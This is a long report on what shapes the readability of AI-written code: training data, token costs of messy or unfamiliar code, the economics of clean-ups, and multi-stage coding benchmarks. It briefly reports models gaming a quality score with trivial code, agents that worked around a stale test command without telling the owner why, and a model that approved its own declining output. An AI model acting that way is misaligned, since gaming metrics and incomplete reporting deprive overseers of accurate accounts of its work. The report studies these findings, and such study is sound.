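Supporters and opponents of the dependence argument both expect agents' needs to determine what code looks like. A third position is that language models write recognisable code because people wrote most of the code they learned from, and that these models work best on code that resembles it. On this view, a model names a function `late_fee` rather than `f` because programmers usually choose such names, and it would do so even if nobody would ever open the file again.

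The training-data argument involves two separate effects. Without other instructions, a model tends to write patterns that were common in its training data. It also makes fewer mistakes, or uses fewer tokens, when the code it reads follows those patterns. A line in the prompt can change what a model writes, but it won't necessarily help the model read an unfamiliar style, as GPT-4.1's trouble with Token Sugar showed. Only the effect on reading gives the owner of a codebase a reason to keep it conventional.

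### What an unfamiliar language costs

Researchers can estimate how much extra work unfamiliar code takes by setting the same problem in several programming languages, since far more code exists in some than in others. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, drew 100 programming-contest problems at random from a larger collection. They had five models solve each problem in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 runs. The agents could see and run all the tests, and had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem.

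Most models solved about as many problems in one language as in another. The main exception was Gemma 4, which at some point reached a correct solution in 84% of its Python runs but only 62% of its OCaml runs. The number of tokens that the models wrote varied much more. Because a hard problem takes many tokens in any language, the researchers fitted this equation separately for each model:

log(output tokens) = baseline for the problem + effect of the language + random variation

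Raising *e* to the power of the language effect gives the cost of that language relative to Python on the same problem.

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Across Gemma, Qwen and GLM, the median OCaml run used 6,706 output tokens, compared with 2,548 for Python. The programs themselves were too short to explain the gap. The median OCaml solution was 272 tokens long, about the same as in Java and 82 more than in Python. Much of the difference came from repairs. On one problem, Gemma kept the same algorithm but got stuck on the same few type errors 14 times. Once it identified the error, the algorithm passed every test.

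Agents sometimes put off writing in the unfamiliar language. GPT-5.5 often ran Python while working on a problem in another language, most often for OCaml (27% of problems). On one OCaml problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns exploring in Python, then wrote an OCaml solution that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a more extreme version. Asked for programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two notoriously difficult languages to write, the strongest agents wrote programs in a familiar language that generated the required code. A team that kept those generators would still have code people could read, even though the generated code was close to illegible.

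It isn't clear how many of the extra tokens are due to a shortage of training data. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less of OCaml. Scarcity could therefore explain why Qwen needed the most tokens for OCaml. But it can't explain why four of the five models needed 18% to 34% more tokens for Java than for Python, or why GPT-5.5 needed no more for OCaml than for Java.

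The languages also differ in design. Java, Rust and OCaml all have type checkers, which can stop a whole program over a mistake that Python might allow. Developers may also have used more Python in later training, since models are usually tested in it. Researchers could separate these explanations by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of OCaml and checking whether its disadvantage shrinks. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) has a similar difficulty. It finds that models do better with popular languages and frameworks, but it can't show how much of that gap comes from AI rather than from advantages that popular tools already had.

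Wu and colleagues' experiment also used short, self-contained programs, so it is only indirect evidence about reading a large codebase. OCaml is readable to people who know it. If familiarity does explain the results, models favour common code, which isn't always easy for people to follow.

### Why unusual code stays unusual

Models' familiarity with conventional code can help perpetuate it. Ustynov (2026) estimates in *Beyond Human-Readable* that an agent needs 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to read 800 lines of code in a single file, but 15 tool calls and more than 20,000 tokens to read the same logic spread over 15 files. This suggests that agents would benefit from larger files. But models have been trained on millions of programs that follow the conventional advice to divide code into small parts, and on far fewer that are organised for agents. An agent might therefore make more mistakes in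 larger files, and a team that had merged its code might split it up again. The next models would then have no more merged code to learn from than the last.

Ustynov calls this problem the training distribution paradox. A structure that ought to suit agents may suit them badly because it is rare in their training data. A team at OpenAI prefers "boring" technology for its agents partly because it is common in that data. The paradox can also preserve conventions that people find tiresome but that are very familiar to models. In Ustynov's example, a typical Java web service spreads about 170 lines over at least eight files to handle one kind of request, and only about 18 of those lines are business logic.

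Ustynov tested how well a model reads logs, the records a running program keeps of what it does, but didn't test the paradox on code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same five questions about the same 200 events, logged in several formats. Replacing ordinary words with abbreviations made the file 17% shorter but increased the tokens used in the session by 67%, because the model had to work out what the abbreviations meant. It answered every question correctly in both formats.

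This result fits the training-data argument, but the abbreviations had also removed information, so even a person who had read many logs would have struggled with them. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because there was only one session per format.

The paradox may already be weakening for new tools and libraries. In *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, Willison (2026) recalls that a couple of years earlier, models seemed much better at Python and JavaScript than at less common languages. He now finds that agents work well with tools too new or private to be in their training data, because they read the documentation, copy existing examples and test the result. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' token counts, since an agent can succeed with an unfamiliar tool and still use 30% more tokens.

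Willison distinguishes the tools agents can use from the tools they choose. He cites a study in which researchers prompted Claude Code more than 2,000 times and found that it chose a few products, such as Stripe for payments, almost every time. So training data can still strongly influence what models write even as they get better at reading unfamiliar code.

### Whether later training changes the style

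Reinforcement learning on tests could gradually replace the style that a model learned in pretraining. This kind of reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes using it on a wide range of realistic coding tasks. But *Show and Tell* (2025) notes that the tests do not specify a style.

In small models, pretraining largely determines that choice. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mathematical material that included up to three sets of worked solutions. Two sets gave the solutions as code, each in its own recognisable format, and the third gave them in English. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to school maths problems. A model with 150 million parameters was giving nearly all its answers in one format before it had gone through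 the training problems once.

The surviving format was usually the most accurate one, even if the model had used it less often at the start. But in one case, doubling the amount of a rival format in pretraining made the model settle on that format instead, and accuracy fell. Reinforcement learning also affected details as small as punctuation, making a model that had seen only one set of solutions more consistent in how it punctuated the description at the top of each function.

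So reinforcement learning amplified a style already in the data rather than creating a new one. This is good evidence for the training-data argument, but it comes from tiny models and easy problems. Much longer training on hard programming tasks might lead to styles that were rare or absent in the data. The amplified style also depended on model size, since a billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture shifted toward English solutions.

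A commercial model's coding habits can change almost completely from one generation to the next. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical prompts for 22 machine-learning competitions and measured how often each model used particular words. One was `exist_ok`, an option that prevents an error when a program tries to create a folder that already exists. It appeared in 20 of 22,000 programs by GPT-4o and in 21,922 by GPT-5.2. Human programmers use this option too, so it doesn't make the newer code harder to recognise. But the habit probably wouldn't have changed this much if pretraining had fixed it firmly. The comparison can't show which stage of training caused the change.

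Closely related models can also differ in style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that two such models wrote different comments even in simple "Hello World" programs. The paper attributes the difference to fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples.

GPT-5 is a clearer case of a model whose default code was hard for people to read. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, Cursor's team tested the model before its release and found its code good but sometimes too terse, with mostly single-letter variable names. The team added a short instruction asking for clear names, comments where needed and straightforward control flow, and the code became much more readable. Training on human code hadn't been enough to make GPT-5 write readable code by default, but the model could do so when instructed. Further training can also change a model's defaults,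 and 50 examples can be enough to change how it formats code.

Developers could also reward readability directly. *RLPF* (2026) describes a model rewarded for the speed of its code as well as its correctness. About 85% of its correct programs were faster than a baseline. A model rewarded only for correctness solved about as many problems, but many of its programs were slow. For readability, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes reward models, which learn from people's judgements of code and score new code during training.

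It is hard to find a score that models can't exploit. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that optimising a single automatic measure of quality encourages models to game it. Some learned to write trivial code that scored well. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether models that reason at greater length write longer code, although some reinforcement learning methods are known to lengthen models' answers.

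### When models learn from AI-written code

The training-data argument assumes that people wrote the data, and this is becoming less true. As agents publish more code, developers who train new models on public repositories will collect more agent-written code. Even in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, other AI models had written all three sets of worked solutions, so the styles that reinforcement learning amplified were not purely human.

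So far, AI seems to have made the names in public code more conventional. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 22,000 repositories linked to scientific papers. In these repositories, the share of Python function names in snake case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `late_fee`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Longer names also became more common. Models use both snake case and longer names more than people do. Some of these trends began before language models were in wide use, so AI probably accounts for only part of the change.

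*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) found a similar pattern in six languages. Among repositories created in September 2025, those whose history mentioned an AI tool used longer names than the rest and made more use of whichever naming pattern was already common in the language. In Python, 80.2% of their function names were in snake case, against 73.2% in the other repositories. Naming styles in new Python repositories also became about 20% less varied between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Tamura and Tsugawa caution that none of this proves AI was the cause. A mention of Claude in a project's history, for instance, doesn't show that Claude wrote the code.

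More conventional names should help human readers, but names are only part of readability. The bloated `late_fee` has excellent names. If models often add checks that can't matter, those checks will enter the training data along with the good names.

Human code can still influence what models write when it is in their context. Xu and colleagues compared the words in people's Python solutions with those in models' solutions to the same problems, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. When the models worked from scratch, the average similarity was between 0.21 and 0.27, depending on the model. When they revised a person's solution, it was between 0.50 and 0.85. Some increase was inevitable, since the models had been told to start from that solution, but an agent that extends a human-written module will probably stay closer to the module's style than one that starts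 from scratch. As agents replace human-written modules, fewer of these examples will remain.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied what happens when a model learns repeatedly from its own code. In each round, the model writes programs, a reviewer accepts or rejects them, and the model trains on those accepted. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the reviewer accepts it. The share of *c* in the next round's training data is then proportional to

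*p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*)

A fixed rule against pointless checks would give programs that contain them a low *r*, so those programs would become rarer each round. But if the reviewer comes to accept everything the model writes, *r* is the same for every program and the review has no effect.

Something similar happened when models reviewed their own work. In the clearest case, a model accepted more and more of its own programs while its scores on programming tests fell. Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiled, sometimes slowed the decline, but every model still ended with lower scores than it started with. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) also reports steady decline over ten generations of a model, each retrained on the previous generation's Python code. Both experiments measured how well the models performed, not how readable their code was. Developers of commercial models can also mix in human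 code and use stronger tests, so their models may not decline in the same way.

The style of AI-written code could drift even if models' performance doesn't. In the online discussion of messy AI code, another commenter worried that messy habits would become hard to remove once they filled the training data, because models would learn that AI-written code looks that way. Models would still work best on familiar code, but that code would increasingly be in the style of earlier models. People might learn to read it with practice, particularly if it was consistent, but the training-data argument doesn't guarantee that they could.

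### How its predictions differ

If the dependence argument is right, a payment module that agents consult every day should be more readable than a script they run once. Under the training-data argument, the two should be about equally readable, because agents write both with the same habits.

The arguments also imply different results if developers rewarded models for writing code that later agents can easily change. Supporters of the dependence argument expect this to make code clearer to people as well. If the training-data argument is right, the reward would mainly select among styles the models already know, so the result would depend on the training data. If developers instead kept rewarding only passed tests, but for much longer, the habits models learned from human code might gradually fade. Rereading code would restore those habits only if the effort it took affected training or instructions,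 as the dependence argument requires.

Agents should need to reread code for as long as they maintain software, but the influence of human-written training data may fade, since each generation of models can learn from a larger share of AI-written code. In the meantime, that influence could keep code readable to people even where agents would eventually do better with a different style.

GPT-5's single-letter names are a problem for both arguments. The model had learned from human code, and later sessions would have to read what it wrote, but it still didn't use clear names by default. Cursor's team asked for clear names because Cursor's users had to review the edits.

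## How much messy code costs an agent

The dependence argument holds only if messy code causes agents to use more tokens or make more mistakes. The most direct test is to give an agent the same task in two versions of a program that behave identically, one clean and one messy. Real programs seldom come in such pairs, so Trivedi and Schmitt had agents create them.

### The same program, clean and messy

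They chose six repositories, three mainly in Java and three mainly in Python. Three were Sonar's private projects, which were already clean, so agents made messy versions of them by copying the contents of helper functions into the functions that called them, duplicating logic, adding dead code and occasionally merging modules into single files. The other three were public projects, which agents cleaned up by working through SonarQube's warnings, deleting dead branches and breaking up some very long functions. In both cases the agents kept rerunning the program's tests to check that its behaviour hadn't changed. The messy version of one private project had 2,825 warnings and the clean version had 94.

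Trivedi and Schmitt then prepared 33 tasks. They described what the program should do after each change but named no files or functions, so the agent had to find the right place itself. Fourteen tasks required changes in two or more modules, 13 led into a dense function or class, and six were controls in code that was the same in both versions. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried each task ten times in each version, for a total of 660 runs.

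The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness didn't help it succeed. But the agent did less work on the cleaner code, using 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also went back to files it had already edited 34% less often, and these returns were less frequent in all six repositories. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret them as a sign of uncertainty about the earlier edit.

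The token saving was much less consistent. Outside the controls, the agent used fewer input tokens on the cleaner side in 16 of 27 tasks and more in the other 11. If both sides were equally likely to use fewer tokens, there would still be a 22% chance of the cleaner side doing so in at least 16 tasks. Individual tasks ranged from a 47% saving to a 44% increase, with a median saving of 4.5%. Even in the controls, which should have shown no difference, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens on the cleaner side. Chance can evidently move an average over a few tasks by several per cent, so 7% is only a rough estimate.

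Most of the reduction in input tokens came from tasks that crossed module boundaries, where usage fell by 10.7%. Usage rose by 1.8% in tasks that led into a dense function or class.

One was in commons-bcel, a library for working with bytecode, the instructions that make up compiled Java programs. The agent had to add a note about each instruction's effect on the stack to the library's printed output. In the messy version, two parallel functions each contained a list of cases several hundred lines long. The clean-up replaced each with a short function that passed the work to about ten named helpers. On the cleaned-up version, the agent used 35% fewer input tokens, opened 25% fewer files and edited 31% fewer lines. The files were no smaller, and one was larger. The agent saved tokens because it could search for the relevant helper instead of reading the whole list.

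The other task was in Genie, which launches jobs on computing clusters. The agent had to limit the number of jobs a cluster could run at once. The clean-up had added helpers around the main launch function but left its central logic unchanged. The agent used 8% more input tokens on the cleaner version, because the surrounding work was spread over more functions and the part it needed was no easier to find. So a clean-up that removes warnings can still slightly increase the number of tokens an agent uses.

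In one private project, the clean version had about 8,200 more lines of comments than the messy version, and the agent used about the same number of input tokens on both. Trivedi and Schmitt removed redundant comments until the two versions roughly matched, and the agent then used 18% fewer input tokens on the clean version. Some of that saving came from shorter files, and after they adjusted for file length it was 13%. They ran each task only five times per version for this check, and they don't conclude that their main result was too low. But the check suggests that wordy comments can cancel out the tokens an agent saves through better structure.

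### Breaking code while reorganising it

When an agent finishes every task, the results may not show how close it came to failing. Borg and colleagues also tested weaker models, on a job in which mistakes are common. They took 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, each 60 to 120 lines long and containing at least one code smell. Half were healthy by the CodeHealth measure. The researchers asked each model to reorganise the code to make it more maintainable, then ran the contest's tests. They counted a file as broken if any test failed.

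| Model or agent | Healthy files broken | Unhealthy files broken | Relative reduction on healthy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17% (not significant) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27% (not significant) |

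The five mid-sized models all broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. For Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code the difference wasn't significant, though in relative terms their reductions were about as large as those of the weaker models. To save money, the researchers gave these two only 1,000 files each, and Claude Code broke just 19 healthy files and 26 unhealthy ones. That sample is too small to distinguish a useful effect from none, so the table doesn't really show that code quality stops affecting strong models.

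Claude Code also took fewer risks, barely changing the structure of messy code and so having little opportunity to break it. Among the files it didn't break, it left the CodeHealth score unchanged in 69% of the healthy ones and 61% of the unhealthy ones, mostly because it only renamed and reformatted code.

Borg and colleagues also checked whether unhealthy code surprises models. They used perplexity, which for a text of *N* tokens is

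perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Perplexity differed only slightly between healthy and unhealthy code, and not in a consistent direction. Gemma's median was 2.09 on healthy code and 2.02 on unhealthy code, while Qwen's was 1.73 and 1.77. Perplexity therefore doesn't track CodeHealth, which earlier research had found to agree well with people's judgements of maintainability, so models may not find code hard for the same reasons as people. The bloated `late_fee` suggests why, since a model that has seen a few pointless checks can easily predict another, but a person still has to work out whether it matters.

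CodeHealth was better than perplexity or length at predicting which files a model would break, but simple decision trees that used all three measures did only slightly better than guessing. Healthy code lowers the risk across thousands of files, but a team can't learn much from CodeHealth about whether a model will break a particular file.

### When a clean-up pays for itself

These results provide measured numbers for judging when tidying is worthwhile. If a clean-up uses *c* tokens and saves *s* tokens on each of *n* later tasks, it is worthwhile when *n* × *s* > *c*.

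Trivedi and Schmitt cite an average of about 4 million tokens per task for leading models on SWE-bench Verified. If cleaner code saves 7% of that, *s* is 280,000 tokens. A clean-up that uses 1 million tokens then breaks even on the fourth task, and one that uses 100 million breaks even after about 357. The table also shows the result for their median saving of 4.5%, and for a hypothetical saving of 1% by a model that messy code barely affects.

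| Saving per task | Clean-up costing 1 million tokens | Clean-up costing 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (280,000 tokens) | 4 tasks | about 357 tasks |
| 4.5% (180,000 tokens) | 6 tasks | about 556 tasks |
| 1% (40,000 tokens) | 25 tasks | 2,500 tasks |

The calculation assumes that a saving measured in six repositories carries over to an average task elsewhere, and that every later task benefits from the part the team cleaned. It also assumes that the code stays clean, that the clean-up breaks nothing, and that a token costs the same for tidying as for later work. The last assumption is fairly safe, because both kinds of work consist mostly of input, much of it repeated. If it holds, cheaper tokens wouldn't change the number of tasks needed, since *s* and *c* would fall by the same proportion.

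The assumption about what a clean-up achieves is less well supported. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) measured how many tokens an agent used to tidy 24,620 contest solutions in C++, Java and Python, typically 100 to 170 lines long. Relying on its own judgement, the agent mostly renamed things and used 37,000 to 54,000 tokens per file, depending on the language. With access to CodeHealth reports, it made more structural changes, such as splitting up long functions, and used 162,000 to 214,000 tokens per file.

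Cleaning a short file takes around 200,000 tokens, so 1 million tokens is enough for five. Four tasks would save that many tokens only if those five files were responsible for the whole 7%, which is conceivable if agents use them constantly. A program of 120,000 lines, about the size of Genie, would be equivalent to 800 files of 150 lines. Cleaning all of it would take 160 million tokens, and agents would need to complete about 570 tasks to save that many. A company whose agents complete 20 tasks a day on the program would get there in a month, but a small team might need years. Real files also depend on each other, so cleaning them would probably take more tokens than cleaning contest solutions.

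Clean-ups can also fail. Given the CodeHealth reports, the agent failed to produce a working file in 21% of cases in Python, 31% in Java and 40% in C++. It was running a mid-sized model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, and couldn't see the tests, so a stronger agent with good tests should do better. Clean-ups were riskiest on the worst files, where they might also help most. On those files, the agent was less likely to produce a working improvement with the reports than without them, because it attempted larger changes.

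The earlier example of a $100 repair showed that avoided mistakes could be worth far more than saved tokens. Trivedi and Schmitt's pass rates provide no evidence of such a benefit, at least for Sonnet 4.6 on tasks of this difficulty. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether the agent had broken the repository's existing tests, so some mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

Clean code could also save money by making a cheaper model good enough. Madeyski (2026), in *Triage*, proposes sending tasks on healthy code to a cheap model first and repeating them with an expensive one if the tests fail. This costs less than always using the expensive model if the cheap model's pass rate is higher than the ratio of its price to the expensive model's. For example, a model that costs a fifth as much has to pass more than 20% of the time.

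If the cheap model succeeds on 50% of tasks in messy code and 60% in clean code, cleaning the code cuts the average cost per task from 70% to 60% of the expensive model's price. Borg and colleagues' mid-sized models broke healthy files 9 to 15 percentage points less often than unhealthy ones, so the assumed 10-point gap is reasonable. Madeyski's paper proposes a way to test the idea but reports no results. The saving also depends on tests that reliably catch the cheap model's failures.

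### Whether the cost shrinks as models improve

Madeyski suggests that Borg and colleagues got their results because clean code reduces the number of reasoning steps needed to trace what depends on what. This helps a small model, while a leading model can handle the extra complexity of messy code. If so, as models improve, more of them would be able to work in messy code almost as well as in clean code, which would weaken the dependence argument.

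An older test, Gilboy's *Does Working with Bad Code Make Agents Worse?*, fits this view. Gilboy gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI nine small tasks in code that another model had made progressively worse. The agents succeeded 56% of the time when the most complex function in the starting code had a complexity above 9, and 82% of the time otherwise. Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well out of date. Sonnet 4.6 later showed no such drop in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, but the tasks were different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

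People may instead respond to better models by giving them harder work, where clear code matters again. Sonnet 4.6 passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on both the clean and messy versions, which left little room for cleaner code to raise its score. It might have done noticeably worse on the messy versions if the tasks had been harder. Clean code also saved more tokens on tasks that crossed modules, which suggests it would help more with bigger jobs, since those usually involve more modules.

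*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) predicts that simpler code will become more valuable as agent-written codebases reach millions of lines, though its experiments don't yet show this. Agents given feedback on complexity wrote simpler code, but none of the models became detectably better at passing tests they hadn't seen. One reason is that many failures came from misread specifications or missed cases in code that was already simple.

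Agents can already fail because the code they build on is poorly designed. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), some agents wrote libraries and others used them to write programs. Most of the agent-written libraries for command-line programs lacked an easy way to recognise shortened option names. On problems that needed this, agents using those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than agents whose libraries provided it. An audit of 810 overlong solutions attributed 82% of the excess mainly to limitations of the library, most often because it was too rigid or too wordy to use. However, these faults concern what a library offers, so a readable library could have them too.

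The best recent evidence on cost comes from code review. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had agents review and fix 465 sets of proposed changes from 246 public repositories, all written by coding agents. They ran the whole process in August 2026 with each of three models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6. They fitted this equation separately for each model:

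log(tokens) = effect of CodeHealth + effect of log(lines changed) + effect of the language + effect of the repository + random variation

For changes of the same size, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 6.1% fewer tokens for DeepSeek, 4.8% for Qwen and 3.5% for Sonnet 5. A typical healthy change scored 6.9 points higher than a typical unhealthy one, which corresponded to 35%, 29% and 22% fewer tokens, respectively. For Sonnet 5, the difference was about 91,000 tokens per review. The agents took more steps on unhealthy code and read more of it, but didn't write more comments.

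Most of this may be an effect of long files. The median file was 2,146 lines long in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one. The agents could read at most 500 lines at a time, so a typical unhealthy file took five calls to read in full. Once the researchers adjusted for file length, CodeHealth no longer made a significant difference for any of the models. They argue that long files largely result from poor design, so the adjustment removes part of what they wanted to measure. But the result also means that a team can't expect the saving if it raises the score without shortening the files. Ustynov's estimate that agents would benefit from merging small files doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since that example involved a file of only 800 lines.

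Messy code can also use more tokens per line. Wirdemann, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation*, counted the tokens in nearly 20,000 Java and C++ contest solutions. The median file in the lowest CodeHealth group had about 45% more tokens than the median file in the highest. The association remained when they compared files with the same number of lines, but in Python it disappeared. A more capable model still has to process these extra tokens if it reads the whole file, although it might manage to read less of it.

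Gullstrand Heander and colleagues conclude that the order of the three models' savings in the review study isn't evidence about the effect of capability. Sonnet 5, the strongest, had the smallest saving, which would fit Madeyski's view, but it had the largest in a pilot with 45 other changes. Its estimate in the review study is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 6.8% per point. They didn't test the largest models then available, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

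So as of August 2026, messy code still made agents use more tokens, at least with models just below the top. In these experiments it had little or no effect on whether strong agents succeeded, but the tasks may have been too easy to reveal one. A better test would give several models from one family the same pairs of clean and messy repositories, with tasks that become harder until even the strongest model often fails. If every model succeeded less often in the messy repositories on the tasks it found hard, better models would only have postponed the need for clear code.

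Nearly all the measurements come from people who work for or with sellers of code-quality tools. Trivedi and Schmitt also chose the repositories, oversaw the making of both versions and prepared the tasks. However, they found no change in the pass rate, which does little to promote Sonar, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues registered their hypothesis and analysis before they had complete results. University researchers without such ties found a smaller effect in a related comparison. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used about 3% more tokens when building on their own earlier changes than on human developers' changes, in cases where they succeeded with both.

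An extra cost of a few per cent is easy to overlook, especially if the agent always finishes the job. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes the same problem with out-of-date instructions. When a project's instruction file contained an old test command, agents almost always tried it, then found a way around it and completed the task. They mentioned where the old command had come from in only 2 of 133 runs. The owner paid for the extra work every time. Correcting one line would have prevented it, but the owner could not tell from the result that the line was wrong.

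## Whether agents write code that later agents can build on

Messy code makes agents use more tokens, though in experiments so far it has seldom stopped strong agents from finishing a task. The dependence argument holds only if this extra token use also influences how agents write code. If it does, an agent that keeps extending its own program should keep the program easy to extend, and later agents should do about as well on agents' code as on people's. Several experiments in 2026 tested these predictions.

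### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in total. The agent writes a program for the first stage and extends it at every later one. The agent starts each stage without the earlier conversation, so it has only the new specification and its own code to work from. The specification describes what the program must do but not how to organise it, and the agent never sees the tests.

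In one problem, agents build a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files, and later stages add other languages, searches based on the code's structure, and automatic fixes. An agent that spreads Python-specific logic through its first version will have a lot to rewrite.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. They first give each function *f* a mass, based on its cyclomatic complexity and its number of lines:

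mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*)

Erosion is then

erosion = mass of functions with a complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, so erosion is 72 / 108 = 0.67. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 64 lines and a complexity of 16, erosion rises to 0.78. If it writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.57.

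Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

If 10 of the original program's 72 lines match a wasteful pattern and 12 are duplicates, with 4 in both groups, its verbosity is 18 / 72 = 0.25. The bloated `late_fee` has a complexity of only 7, so a program full of such functions would have an erosion of zero, even if its pointless checks gave it a high verbosity.

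Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth stage, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. The function had grown to 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92.

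The best agent, running GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages, and no agent passed every stage of any problem. A stage counts only if the program also passes all the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages, and the tests of the main new features in 66.8%.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects written by people. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose on average (0.44 against 0.19) and twice as eroded (0.68 against 0.34). People's projects also tend to get worse over time, with erosion rising in 53% of them and verbosity in 68%, but the changes are smaller. Erosion grew by about 0.026 per stage in the agents' programs, compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled versions of the human projects. These rates are only roughly comparable because each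 stage adds a whole set of features, while the amount of work between sampled versions can vary a lot.

The decline may not have done the agents much harm. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of that stage (0.17). The program's length correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). Some of this could be because programs are longest in the later stages, which may also be harder. But at least within eight stages, agents seem to have had little to gain from breaking up their huge functions and more from keeping the whole program short.

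### Newer models

Some developers' models have improved on these measures. The table shows averages across all stages, with no special instructions about quality.

| Model or group | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
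| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models wrote steadily better code on both measures, while the Claude Opus and Kimi models got slightly worse. All these models share the need to reread their own code, so that need alone can't explain why only OpenAI's improved. Differences in training are a likely reason, though the harness may also have contributed, since each company's models ran in a different one.

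The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page had no scores for newer models in October 2026, so it doesn't show whether either trend holds for today's leading models. Kadam tested 13 newer models on a wider set of benchmarks and found that maintainability rose with capability. The newest models still have difficulty writing code for other agents to use. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design libraries for other agents, the highest pass rate Snorkel AI lists is 48.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

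### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a prompt that told three OpenAI models to avoid huge functions, unusual defensive checks, heavy nesting and comments that a person wouldn't add. They describe the improvement as "up to a third" in the abstract, but report as much as 62.3% for erosion in the main text. Their table of averages implies that the prompt cut erosion by 34% to 57% and verbosity by 27% to 34%, depending on the model.

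With the prompt, the code started out much cleaner, but it mostly kept getting worse at about the same rate as without it. Only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it started with. The prompt also raised the cost of each stage by 11% to 25%, and GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of stages with it, compared with 14.8% without it. So a team that wants clean code may have to pay more and accept more failures, at least with these models and this prompt.

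Asking for quality can even backfire. When Kadam asked four models for a single answer to each problem, adding a request for quality increased maintainability warnings for every model and barely changed the code's complexity.

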